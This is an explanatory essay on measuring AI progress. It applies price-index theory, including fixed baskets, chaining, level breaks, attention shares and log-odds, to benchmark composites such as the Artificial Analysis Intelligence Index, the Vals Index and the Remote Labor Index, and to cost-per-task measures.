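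In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, because it was saturated. The company also gave more weight to tests in which models work as agents, using software tools over many steps. GDPval-AA received 20 percent of the weight, more than any other benchmark. GDPval-AA's share fell to 10 percent in September and to zero in October.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index, calling it an exceptional evaluation that models had saturated. The benchmark has 198 graduate-level science questions, on which experts with doctorates average 65 percent. The company also wanted to make the index harder to game. Developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, so Artificial Analysis raised the weight of benchmarks with private questions or answers from 20 to 40 percent. That share reached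 45 percent in version 4.3 and 60 percent in version 5.

In its September announcement, the company also said it had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers launched major models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) faces a similar trade-off when it decides how often to replace the CPI's weights. Keeping an old basket makes the series comparable over time, but the basket becomes less relevant every month.

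Version 4.3 brought harder command-line tasks and a broader set of business workflows. Version 5 removed easy questions within a benchmark. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but seven leading models had each solved the same 30 in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis dropped those 30 and scores models on the other 40.

Suppose a model solves all 30 of the dropped problems and 72 percent of the rest. It would score 84 percent on the full set and 72 percent on the hard subset with the same answers. There is a good case for dropping problems that every leading model solves, but the score falls here only because the problem set changed.

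Artificial Analysis removed some benchmarks for reasons other than saturation. The blogger datamager extrapolated recent progress to forecast when the leading models would reach 90 percent on each benchmark in the summer 2026 basket. The forecast dates for τ³-Banking, a test of customer support for a bank, and SciCode, a scientific coding test, were after 2028, but Artificial Analysis removed both by the end of October. It replaced τ³-Banking with a private test of broader workflows, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now marks SciCode as "under review".

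By version 5, none of the ten benchmarks in January's basket remained in its original form. Revised versions of four of them (AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam) make up 45 percent of the current weight, and new benchmarks make up the rest.

### Level breaks

A level break is a jump in a published series caused by a change of basket or method rather than a change in the thing measured. In the January break, top scores fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 or below on version 4.0, according to VentureBeat. DeepLearning.AI reported a leading score of 51, for GPT-5.2, so the drop was about 22 points, or 30 percent.

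Later breaks are easier to measure because several models have published scores from before and after a change. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* preserves the version 4.0 scores from May 31. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives a July score for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives an early August score for Claude Opus 5. Willison (2026) recorded two more scores in mid-August. The version 4.3 scores come from Artificial Analysis.

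| Model | Before the change | After the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 (v4.0) | 56 (v4.1) | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 (v4.0) | 55 (v4.1) | −5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 (v4.0) | 43 (v4.1) | −11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (v4.1.1) | 51 (v4.3) | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 (v4.1) | 47 (v4.3) | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 (v4.1.1) | 38 (v4.3) | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 (v4.1.1) | 36 (v4.3) | −17 |
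| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (v4.3) | 57 (v5) | +4 |

A single correction could not repair the series, because each model's score changed by a different amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna in August and two points behind it in September. GPT-6 Astra's score even rose when version 5 arrived, partly because that version gives 15 percent of its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra scored 63 percent. Adding a benchmark raises a model's total if the model scores above its own average on it, even if the benchmark is difficult for other models.

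The breaks make comparisons of the headline figure over time misleading. datamager found that the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later. Artificial Analysis' own figure for August 6, 2026 was 63, still below the previous year's. Over the same period, OpenAI's best model went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

Scores within a single version show that the models were improving. On version 4.0's ten benchmarks, the top score rose from 51 in January to 61 at the end of May. Comparing headline scores across versions therefore understates progress, and even makes it look like a decline.

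This understatement arose because Artificial Analysis published the average of a harder basket as the next value of the same index. If it had kept its 2025 basket, the top score would probably have risen slowly towards 100 instead of falling. This is not substitution bias, because the worry about AI benchmarks is that attention might move to easier tests, and Artificial Analysis has mostly moved to harder ones.

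Index compilers often say that a change of method has barely affected the rankings. Artificial Analysis did so in August, when it replaced the models that grade some of its benchmarks. Most scores moved by less than a point, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Stable rankings can reassure someone choosing between current models, but they are weak evidence that the index correctly measures change over time.

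In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to adjust an index of AI service prices for model quality. The adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu then left out the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the price index's annual rate of change moved by 0.49 log points. Removing those benchmarks barely changed the order of the models but did change the distances between them, which a measure of progress depends on.

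### Neither a fixed basket nor a chain

A fixed-basket index would still use the ten benchmarks from January. A chained index could replace them, but it would carry the old level forward, as the CPI does each January. The CPI never includes the difference in cost between the old and new baskets.

Artificial Analysis changes its basket of benchmarks without that step. This is like replacing a $73 CPI basket with a $51 one and reporting that prices had fallen by 30 percent.

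The company has some of the data it would need for a link, since it scores some of the same models on both versions, but it is not obvious how to use that data. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61 to 56 in June, so a link based on it would multiply later scores by 1.09. Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 43, so a link based on it would multiply them by 1.26. BLS avoids this difficulty because each basket has only one cost in the month of the changeover.

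Before version 5, Artificial Analysis partly dealt with changes to its index by replacing the old scores on its website with new ones and drawing its chart of progress over time on the version then in use. All the models on the chart shared one basket of benchmarks, so it had no level breaks, but the basket was the newest one, applied even to models released before it existed. National accountants do something similar when they value every year's output at the latest year's prices. Each new version changed the historical scores, and the earlier figures disappeared from the site. datamager recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and found that one version change had moved published scores by 30 percent on average, and by up to 50 percent for the worst-hit model.

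The remedy also depends on running the new tests on old models. This takes time and money, and developers withdraw some of those models. Of the 87 models that Raschka had matched to Artificial Analysis' pages by November 2, only 15 had a total for version 5. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard of AI trends, dropped the Intelligence Index that month because only the newest models had been re-scored for version 5.

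### An unchanged list, and a second index

A compiler can also avoid level breaks by never changing the basket. Doubleword's *Prediction* uses a fixed basket, though it measures delays instead of scores. For each of 18 benchmarks and sub-indices from Artificial Analysis, it estimates how many months the best open model (one that anyone can download) lags behind the best closed one, then takes the plain average of the 18 lags. No weights need updating, and anyone can check the calculation.

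The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding shrank from 15 months to one or two, but most of the other lags grew moderately, and with equal weights these changes cancelled out. Equal weights are no more neutral than any other weights, since listing three coding tests instead of one would have tripled coding's influence on the average.

For a composite of scores, the larger problem with an unchanged list of benchmarks is saturation. GPT-5.2 scored 96.9 percent on AIME 2025 and 11.6 percent on CritPt, for a plain average of about 54. A later model could raise that average by at most 1.6 points through AIME, even if it were far better at mathematics, but by up to 44 points through CritPt. The two tests have equal weights, but almost all further gains have to come from CritPt, and once models saturate that too, the average stops rising.

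Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. In *Are Open Models Catching Up*, the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that it is a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks. Benchmark creators design their tests to separate the models of their own time. Most models from 2023 would score near zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2026, so the test would barely distinguish between them.

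One basket therefore can't easily both rank the current leaders and measure progress over several years. Ranking requires difficult, up-to-date tests, while measuring progress requires a scale that keeps its meaning when the tests change. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5. The new index estimates capability with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Artificial Analysis's stated reason is that the scale stays consistent over time, so people can compare models released years apart.

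Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page now uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time, but still uses the Intelligence Index to compare each laboratory's best model. The page also charts how the cost of reaching a given level of capability has changed. Those levels are set on the Progress Index, because a threshold of 50 on the Intelligence Index would have meant something different in January, June and October.

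## Do the weights in an AI composite mean what spending shares mean?

In the fruit example, apples took 40 percent of the household's later spending, a share that resulted from what the household chose to buy. Terminal-Bench-Science has 15 percent of the weight in the Intelligence Index because Artificial Analysis set it at that level. The theory of the cost-of-living index depends on the household's purchasing choices, so anyone applying it to AI must first say what counts as a price, a quantity and a share of spending. There are two reasonable ways to do this.

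### Scores as quantities

One way is to treat a benchmark score as a quantity, like pounds of apples, and a benchmark's attention share as its share of spending. An attention share is the share of weight, reporting or testing effort that a benchmark receives in a period. Write a₀ for the attention shares in the earlier period. The Laspeyres quantity index then becomes:

Score index = Σ a₀ × (score₁ ÷ score₀)

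This measures how fast scores are growing on the tests that people were looking at to begin with.

The Intelligence Index averages the scores themselves rather than their relatives. Its weights therefore act as fixed prices, much like the old computer prices in the national accounts. A benchmark's share of the total is its weight times its score, divided by the index. In a plain average of GPT-5.2's 96.9 percent on AIME 2025 and 11.6 percent on CritPt, the two weights are equal, but AIME supplies 89 percent of the total and CritPt 11 percent. Doubling the CritPt score would raise the average by only 11 percent.

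Attention shares also imply prices at which nothing is bought or sold. The household spent $10 on five pounds of apples, so apples cost $2 a pound. If a benchmark gets 25 percent of the attention and scores 50, the same division gives an implied price of half a percent of attention per point. If the score doubles and the attention stays the same, this price halves. But an evaluator can't buy a higher score by giving a test more weight.

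### The cost of a solved task as a price

The other way is to treat the cost of getting a task solved as the price, and what users spend on each kind of task as the weight. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define such a price. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, a user needs 1/R attempts on average to get a correct answer, so:

Cost-of-pass = C ÷ R

A model that charges 50 cents an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $2 per correct answer. For each problem, Erol and colleagues take the cheapest option available, including a human expert, so the cost never exceeds the expert's fee. For competition problems from AIME 2024, the average cost was $15.33 when the only alternative to the expert was the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and $2.03 when it was OpenAI's o3-mini. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it leaves out the cost of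 checking which answer is correct. Checking is free on a test with an answer key but can be expensive at work.

The formulas from the fruit example apply unchanged to prices like these. A Laspeyres index would measure how much less it costs to get the same work done, while a Konüs index would measure how much less a user has to spend to be equally well served.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built something close to the Laspeyres version. They collected 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, and recorded what each had cost. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI model's version of the work. "Autoflation" is then the percentage fall in the cost of the whole bundle when the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, does each project:

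Autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, AI cost) ÷ Σ human cost

An AI model that fails a project counts as having an infinite cost for it, so a human still does the work. Suppose the bundle had two projects, worth $200 and $10,000, and an AI model could do only the smaller one, for $2. It would have automated half the projects, but the cost of the bundle would fall from $10,200 to $10,002, so autoflation would be about 2 percent.

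Benchmark scores don't measure what the work costs. If a new model matches the old one's scores at a tenth of the cost, a score index doesn't change. If the new model scores higher but costs more than a human expert, the index rises even though no user saves money.

### What a spending share reveals

Economists use spending shares as weights because, under the right conditions, a share measures what a good is worth to the buyer. In the fruit example, the household with five pounds of apples and fifteen of grapes spends 40 percent of its budget on apples and 60 percent on grapes. With the tastes invented for the example, one percent more apples would raise its standard of living by 0.4 percent, and one percent more grapes would raise it by 0.6 percent. The effects match the shares because, if the last dollar spent on grapes gave more satisfaction than the last dollar spent on apples, the household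 would move money from apples to grapes until the two were equal.

This argument requires a buyer with a limited budget, so that buying more apples means buying fewer grapes. The buyer must also both pay for the fruit and eat it, so that the choice weighs their own costs against their own benefits. A guest at a free buffet doesn't pay, so they take apples until another one is worth nothing to them, whatever the caterer paid. Tastes must also stay the same between the two periods, as with the Konüs index.

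### Compilers, developers and users

The weights in an index don't divide up a budget, even though they must add up to 100 percent. Moving five points from science to coding costs the compiler nothing and leaves every model exactly as capable as before. Compilers do pay to run the tests, which affects their choice of tests. To save money, Vals AI uses only 50 of the 120 command-line tasks in one of the coding benchmarks in its *Vals Index*, a composite of professional tasks. But the weights don't follow these costs, and the compiler doesn't benefit from the abilities it weights.

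A compiler's weights depend partly on how well the available tests separate models. Vals AI weights each industry by its share of US gross domestic product (GDP), but in May 2026 it removed law from the index because its legal benchmark had saturated. Law's weight fell from 8.1 percent to zero, then returned to 8.1 percent in August when the company added two new legal benchmarks. Dropping a test that no longer separates models is sensible, but the zero weight did not reflect the value of legal work or how much Americans spent on it.

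A developer choosing which results to publish is constrained by how many numbers readers will look at, but it benefits from the choice by impressing customers and investors. A reporting share therefore measures how useful a benchmark is for promoting the model. The developer can also see the scores before deciding which to report, so the weights may depend on the results. A price index weighted by the goods in a supermarket's advertisements would have the same defect. How a developer divides its training budget between coding and medicine would be more informative, since that choice costs money, but readers cannot learn this from a table of launch results.

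The user who picks tasks for a model comes closest to the household. A small firm that pays for each task gives up something else it could have bought, and it benefits from the work. Many users are less like a household. Employees may choose the tasks while their employer pays. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra for the next task, so they may use the model for jobs worth almost nothing to them. Users also pay for failed attempts, and they don't always notice the failures. Unstable tastes may be the biggest difference, because people are still learning what the models are good for.

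### Reddy and Plener's fixed standard

An index can also use values other than the chooser's own, as long as somebody states what they are. Reddy and Plener (2006), in *The Choice of Index Number*, give the example of two drug addicts who face different prices for food and cocaine. An economist might use the addicts' preferences to predict what they buy, but a very different ranking to compare their cost of living. Reddy and Plener call the benchmark an evaluative standard, a set of baskets that the evaluator considers equally good. An index has a meaning if it equals the least cost of reaching this standard at one set of prices, divided by the least cost at another. This ratio is the Konüs index with the evaluator's judgement in place of the buyer's tastes.

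Their main result, the exogeneity theorem, concerns methods of comparing the cost of living in three or more places or periods. It identifies four properties that a method has together if, and only if, one standard, fixed in advance, accounts for every number the method can produce:

- Every set of results has some interpretation in terms of welfare.
- The comparison of two countries depends only on the data for those two.
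- Only the data matter, and not which country they belong to.
- Comparing two countries directly gives the same answer as comparing them through a third.

These properties require a fixed standard. With one country as the base, the second and third properties mean that any other country's index number can depend only on that country's own prices and purchases. Two countries with identical prices must then have the same number, because otherwise one would need more money than the other to reach the same standard at the same prices. So the number depends on prices alone. A rule that turns prices into the cost of staying equally well off is a cost function, and if it has the right shape, the standard can be worked out from it. The fourth property ensures that every choice of base leads to the same standard.

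A fixed-basket index passes this test because its standard is the basket itself. It always gives the relative cost of buying that basket, even if it is unrealistic to assume that nobody substitutes. The Fisher index passes only when all buyers share the same stable, homothetic tastes of the kind the formula assumes. Otherwise its standard may shift with the data, and comparing results then requires a further judgement about how the standards relate. Reddy and Plener conclude that the case for such formulas is much weaker than most economists believe. That seems too harsh for a single year of consumer prices, because tastes change little in a year and an approximate standard is good enough for many purposes.

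It is a more serious problem for AI composites, although the theorem is about prices and applies to scores only by analogy. The Intelligence Index has a fixed meaning, a score on a stated set of tests, only within one version. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell behind GPT-5.6 Luna in September 2026 because Artificial Analysis had changed the basket, partly because the leading models had saturated GPQA Diamond. The comparison of the two models therefore depended on other models' scores, which the second property rules out.

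Reddy and Plener accept that an evaluator can have good reasons to break that rule. Keeping the tests informative is a good reason, but it doesn't establish that the new basket's skills are worth more than the old one's. Applying a Fisher formula to attention shares wouldn't help either, because the formula works for prices only when spending shares reflect a buyer's tastes, and attention shares don't reflect such tastes.

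### The best case for the analogy

The analogy is much stronger for users and costs. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

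*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found a slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and the number of tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) each model needed to complete a benchmark. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that estimates based on token prices miss the added cost of newer models using more tokens, especially when they reason at length before answering. Even the slowest of these overall rates is far faster than price changes in most of the CPI.

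Substitution bias depends on changes in relative prices, and AI costs have fallen at different rates. Roodman and Bye report that costs fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year for maths problems and 7-fold to 10-fold a year for game puzzles. They also found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold annual decline for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond and a 1.7-fold annual decline for the lowest.

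To see how much this could matter, suppose a user spends half of an AI budget on tasks like the maths problems, whose cost falls 18-fold in a year, and half on tasks like the game puzzles, whose cost falls 8-fold. The user keeps splitting the budget evenly, and so buys relatively more maths:

L = 0.5 ÷ 18 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.090

P = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 8) = 0.077

F = √(L × P) = 0.083

After one year, the cost of the fixed basket has fallen 11-fold and the Fisher index 12-fold, so the fixed basket overstates the cost by 8 percent. The CPI took 26 years to get about 7 percent above its chained version. The gap would be larger if the user moved more of the budget to maths.

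New uses may be a larger source of missed gains. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, argues that people spend more on AI as it gets cheaper, because jobs such as reading every paper on a topic become worth doing. If nobody bought such work before, a basket based on past spending gives it no weight. The Boskin Commission's largest and least certain estimate of bias came from this same problem with new products.

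Using the human expert's fee as the old price doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a lawyer would have charged a firm $200 to check each of its old contracts, but the firm would have paid at most $5 per contract. A model now does it for 50 cents. The measured price has fallen 400-fold, but the firm gains at most $4.50 per contract. Economists would start from $5, the highest price the firm would have paid, but nobody observes that price directly.

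The evidence that relative costs have changed is much better than the evidence that users have shifted their spending in response. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, but a rise in total use doesn't show which tasks gained a larger share. A falling cost for a fixed score also doesn't mean that users' bills are falling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks is rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, and Zhu found that the price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling.

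Part of the price decline may also come from investors' subsidies. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies are selling at a loss. This doesn't matter for a user's cost of living, which depends on the price the user pays, but it does matter for measuring how fast the technology itself is improving. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which many companies can offer in competition with one another, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They put the contribution of better algorithms at about 3-fold a year.

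### Weights taken from use

Even published cost series can depend on weights chosen by the compiler. Artificial Analysis charts the cost per task of reaching a given level of capability, but averages the costs across benchmarks using the weights of the Intelligence Index. Several compilers have tried to base their weights on real-world work instead.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six indices for particular fields. Each weights abilities by how often they appear in the field's real tasks, drawing on a classification of work activities in the style of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Three of the six have these weights:

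| Ability | Benchmark | Legal | Strategy & Ops | Finance & Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | AA-Omniscience | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Avoiding false answers | AA-Omniscience | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Multi-step office work | AA-Briefcase | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Workflows across apps | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| Reasoning | HLE-Diamond | 15% | none | 15% |
| Long documents | GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | 5% |

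These indices do not apply one set of weights to everyone, and frequency of use is a better starting point than a test's ability to separate models. But frequency doesn't measure value. A lawyer may cite cases many times a day, and a single invented one can do more harm than all the others do good. The tests also match the abilities only loosely, since HLE-Diamond's academic questions are used to measure both legal argument and company valuation. And the weights changed when the benchmarks did. In an earlier Japanese version of the page, from when the index still used Humanity's Last Exam, the finance index gave 30 percent to business knowledge and 20 percent to reasoning, compared with 25 and 15 percent now. This difference probably doesn't reflect an equally large change in accountants' work.

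Vals AI weights each sector by its percentage of US GDP, taken from official statistics. The weights are 8.0 for finance, 5.6 for coding, 1.2 for legal services and 0.5 for tax services, and the index is the weighted average of the four sector scores. The scores below are from November 25, 2026, and each sector's score is the plain average of its benchmark scores.

| Sector | Weight | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
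|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52% | 73.5 | 72.6 |
| Coding | 37% | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| Legal | 8% | 25.6 | 38.0 |
| Tax | 3% | 32.1 | 54.9 |
| Vals Index | | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Plain average of the four sectors | | 52.3 | 59.5 |

Whether Claude or Gemini is ahead depends on the choice of weights. Claude leads by about one point with the GDP weights, but Gemini would lead by seven with equal weights. One argument for the GDP weights is that they reflect how much each industry's productivity affects national output. A 1 percent rise in productivity throughout finance would add about 0.08 percent to output, against 0.005 percent for tax services. The GDP figures are also public and don't depend on which model does well.

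A benchmark score doesn't measure productivity, however, and an industry's size doesn't show how much of its work AI could do. Vals AI itself calls the method a "vast oversimplification". The method uses the whole information sector to represent coding, although that sector includes broadcasting and telecommunications and excludes a bank's own programmers, who count towards finance. The four sectors together make up only 15.3 percent of GDP. In the *Vals Multimodal Index*, a variant the company has retired, a test of marking handwritten school mathematics carried the entire weight of education, a sector worth about $270 billion.

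The Remote Labor Index has weights closer to true spending shares, because most of its projects come from work that clients bought. Expensive projects count for more, as they should in a price index. The median project cost $200 and the average $633, so the cheaper half accounts for at most about a sixth of the total. The selection of projects is still arbitrary. Mazeika and colleagues posted one job advertisement for each eligible category of work, bought samples from the freelancers who responded, and excluded projects that were hard to evaluate, including any that needed interaction with a client. The final bundle covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, and each category's share of the bundle may not match its share of client spending there.

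Usage records show what people ask models to do. Stewart reports that Epoch AI has built a tool for exploring how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, using metadata from 8.3 million messages. Weights based on such records could change as users take up new kinds of work, without a compiler having to revise them. But unlike spending shares, message counts give the same weight to a request for a birthday poem and a request to find an error in a contract. They also give more weight to a user who needs five attempts to get a right answer than to one who needs a single attempt.

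Billing records sorted by kind of task would be better, since they show what customers were willing to pay for. But they would leave out work that customers still give to people because no model can do it well enough. A basket built from these records would give that work no weight until a model could do it, and so would miss the saving when it came.

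## What happens to the index if attention moves to easier benchmarks?

Without billing records, attention shares are the only observable weights for AI. If scores stand in for quantities and attention shares for spending shares, two benchmarks are enough to show how each index responds when attention moves.

Suppose evaluators at first divide their attention equally between an easy benchmark and a hard one, and later give 80 percent of it to the easy one. The effect on the index depends on how the best model's scores change in the meantime. The score that grows by the larger factor is the easy benchmark's in the "easy-led" case below and the hard benchmark's in the "hard-led" case.

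| | Attention share | Scores, easy-led case | Scores, hard-led case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 50% → 80% | 40 → 80 | 90 → 95 |
| Hard benchmark | 50% → 20% | 10 → 15 | 10 → 30 |

The Laspeyres index (L) weights the score relatives by the old attention shares, and the Paasche index (P) by the new ones. In the easy-led case the relatives are 2 and 1.5, so L = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 and P = 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 2 + 0.2 ÷ 1.5) = 1.875. In the hard-led case they are 1.06 and 3. The full results are:

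| | Easy-led case | Hard-led case |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres index | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Paasche index | 1.875 | 1.21 |
| Fisher index | 1.81 | 1.57 |
| Average score, weights fixed at 50/50 | 25 → 47.5 (× 1.90) | 50 → 62.5 (× 1.25) |
| Average score, weights moving to 80/20 | 25 → 67 (× 2.68) | 50 → 82 (× 1.64) |

The easy-led case supports the suspicion that a fixed set of benchmarks understates progress. The Laspeyres index grows by 75 percent, while the Fisher index, which would form one link of a chain, grows by 81 percent. In the hard-led case, the same shift of attention has the opposite effect, with the Laspeyres index growing by 103 percent and the Fisher index by only 57 percent.

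Most composites average scores rather than their relatives, which reverses the comparison with the Fisher index. With fixed weights, the average score grows by 90 percent in the easy-led case, more than the Fisher index, and by 25 percent in the hard-led case, less than the Fisher index. Equal weights on scores favour the easy benchmark because it supplies 20 of the initial 25 points in the easy-led case and 45 of the initial 50 in the hard-led case. A fixed-weight composite can therefore err in either direction even when everyone agrees on the scores and on where attention went.

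### The jump in level and the difference in growth

The average with moving weights rises from 25 to 67 in the easy-led case, but much of that rise has nothing to do with the model. If evaluators had changed their weights before the model improved, the average would have gone from 25 to 34 on the old scores alone. This jump is the level effect of choosing easier tests:

Level effect = weight moved × (easy score − hard score)

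The level effect here is 0.3 × (40 − 10) = 9 points. If the evaluators shifted the weight after the model improved, it would be 0.3 × (80 − 15) = 19.5 points. In the hard-led case, it is 24 points before the improvement and 19.5 after. The level effect is positive whenever weight moves to a benchmark with a higher score, so an unlinked composite always overstates the models' progress when attention moves to easier tests.

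Linking removes this jump. If the compiler changes the weights at the start, the new average begins at 34, and multiplying it by 25/34 brings it back to the old level of 25. The linked series then ends at 49 instead of 67. In the hard-led case, it ends at 55, compared with 82 without a link and 62.5 with fixed weights. The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices don't need this correction, because they compare each benchmark only with its own earlier score. If neither score changes, all three stay at 1.00 however far attention moves.

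What remains after linking is a difference in growth, and its sign is harder to predict. By the Bortkiewicz identity, it depends on whether the benchmarks that improved faster also gained attention per point. With two benchmarks and attention moving to the easy one, the Laspeyres index shows less growth than the Paasche index only if two conditions hold:

- The easy benchmark's score grows by a larger factor than the hard one's.
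- The ratio of easy to hard attention grows by a larger factor than the ratio of easy to hard scores.

In the easy-led case, the attention ratio grows from 1 to 4 while the score ratio grows only from 4 to 5.33, so both conditions hold. In the hard-led case, the score ratio falls from 9 to about 3.2, so the first condition fails.

The second condition can fail even when attention moves towards the benchmark that improves faster. Suppose the easy score rises from 15 to 90 and the hard score from 10 to 12, and attention moves towards the easy benchmark as before. The Laspeyres index is then 3.60 and the Paasche index 3.33, because the score ratio has grown fivefold and the attention ratio only fourfold. With the same weights, a harmonic average is below an arithmetic one, so attention has to move far enough to make up that gap for the Paasche index to be higher.

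*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) constructs an AI index with moving weights from the best results on 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset. The index gives more weight to benchmarks with more contributions, which is a form of attention share, and it doubles roughly every two and a half to three years. It also counts the introduction of new benchmarks as growth, so it can rise without any change in a model. That is defensible for an index of what the research field produces, which is the paper's aim, but it makes the index unsuitable for measuring how much better the models are.

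*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recalculates each benchmark's weight every period by multiplying three numbers:

Weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how far apart the leading models' scores are, coverage measures how many models have attempted the benchmark, and recency measures how new those models are. A benchmark rated 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, in that order, gets a weight of only 0.054, because few models have attempted it and most of those are old. Coverage gives popular benchmarks more weight, but discrimination falls towards zero as the leading models' scores converge, so saturated benchmarks lose weight. In the hard-led case, the formula might well reduce the easy benchmark's weight, however many developers kept reporting it.

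### Success rates, error rates and log-odds

A rise in the success rate from 90 to 95 percent increases successes by only about 6 percent but halves errors. Which change matters more depends on the user. A firm that sells finished tasks has about 6 percent more to sell, while a firm that pays staff to repair each failure halves its repair bill.

A benchmark score has a limit at each end, so its growth can be measured from zero or from 100, and the two growth factors differ. Prices don't require this choice, because apples that go from $1 to $2 have doubled in price whether the shop counts in dollars or cents.

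A third option is log-odds. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the error rate, so a score of 80 percent has odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They have no upper or lower limit, and swapping successes for errors changes only their sign. Because log-odds can be negative, growth factors make no sense for them, and the obvious summary is a weighted average of the gains.

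The table applies the old and new attention shares to all three measures. The first two rows use the Laspeyres and Paasche formulas, and the last uses the average gain.

| | Easy-led, old shares | Easy-led, new shares | Hard-led, old shares | Hard-led, new shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of success rates | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Fall in error rates | 36% | 62% | 36% | 46% |
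| Gain in log-odds | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1.05 | 0.87 |

In the easy-led case, the old shares give less progress on every scale. In the hard-led case, they give more progress in success rates and log-odds but less in error rates, because which benchmark improved faster depends on the scale. The hard benchmark's successes tripled, but its errors fell by only 22 percent, from 90 to 70, while the easy benchmark's errors halved.

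Even the success scale has an uncertain zero. Ho and colleagues point out that a model can score 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options by guessing. If the easy benchmark were such a test, a score of 40 would mean the model knew roughly 20 percent of the answers, and a score of 80 that it knew roughly 73 percent. The growth factor would then be 3.7 instead of 2. Mistakes in the answer key cause a similar problem at the top of the scale. If they capped scores on the easy benchmark at 95 percent, a model that scored 95 would have no real errors left.

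There is one situation in which the choice of weights doesn't matter at all. Suppose a single capability C determines a model's scores on every benchmark, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The slope describes how sharply scores respond to capability. Ho and colleagues' statistical model has this form:

Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b(C − D_b)))

Dividing the success rate by the error rate and taking the logarithm gives

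Log-odds = α_b(C − D_b)

When capability rises from C₀ to C₁, the difficulty cancels, and the gain on benchmark b is α_b(C₁ − C₀). If every benchmark has the same slope α, the gain is the same on all of them. For any weights w that add up to 1,

Average gain = Σ w_b × α(C₁ − C₀) = α(C₁ − C₀)

The weights have dropped out. Evaluators could move all their attention to the easy benchmark and the measured gain would not change.

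For example, a rise from 40 to 80 percent on the easy benchmark multiplies the odds by six. For the slopes to be equal, the hard benchmark must rise from 10 to 40 percent, which also multiplies the odds by six. The gain in log-odds is then 1.79 on both benchmarks, so the average gain is the same whatever the weights. The other two scales still disagree about the effect of the weights. If attention moves from 50/50 to 80/20 in favour of the easy benchmark, the Laspeyres index of success rates is 3.00 and the Paasche index is 2.22, so the old shares show more progress. Error rates fall by 50 percent with the old shares and 63 percent with the new ones, so the old shares show less progress. Neither difference is evidence about the model, which improved equally on both benchmarks in log-odds, the only measure of improvement the formula uses.

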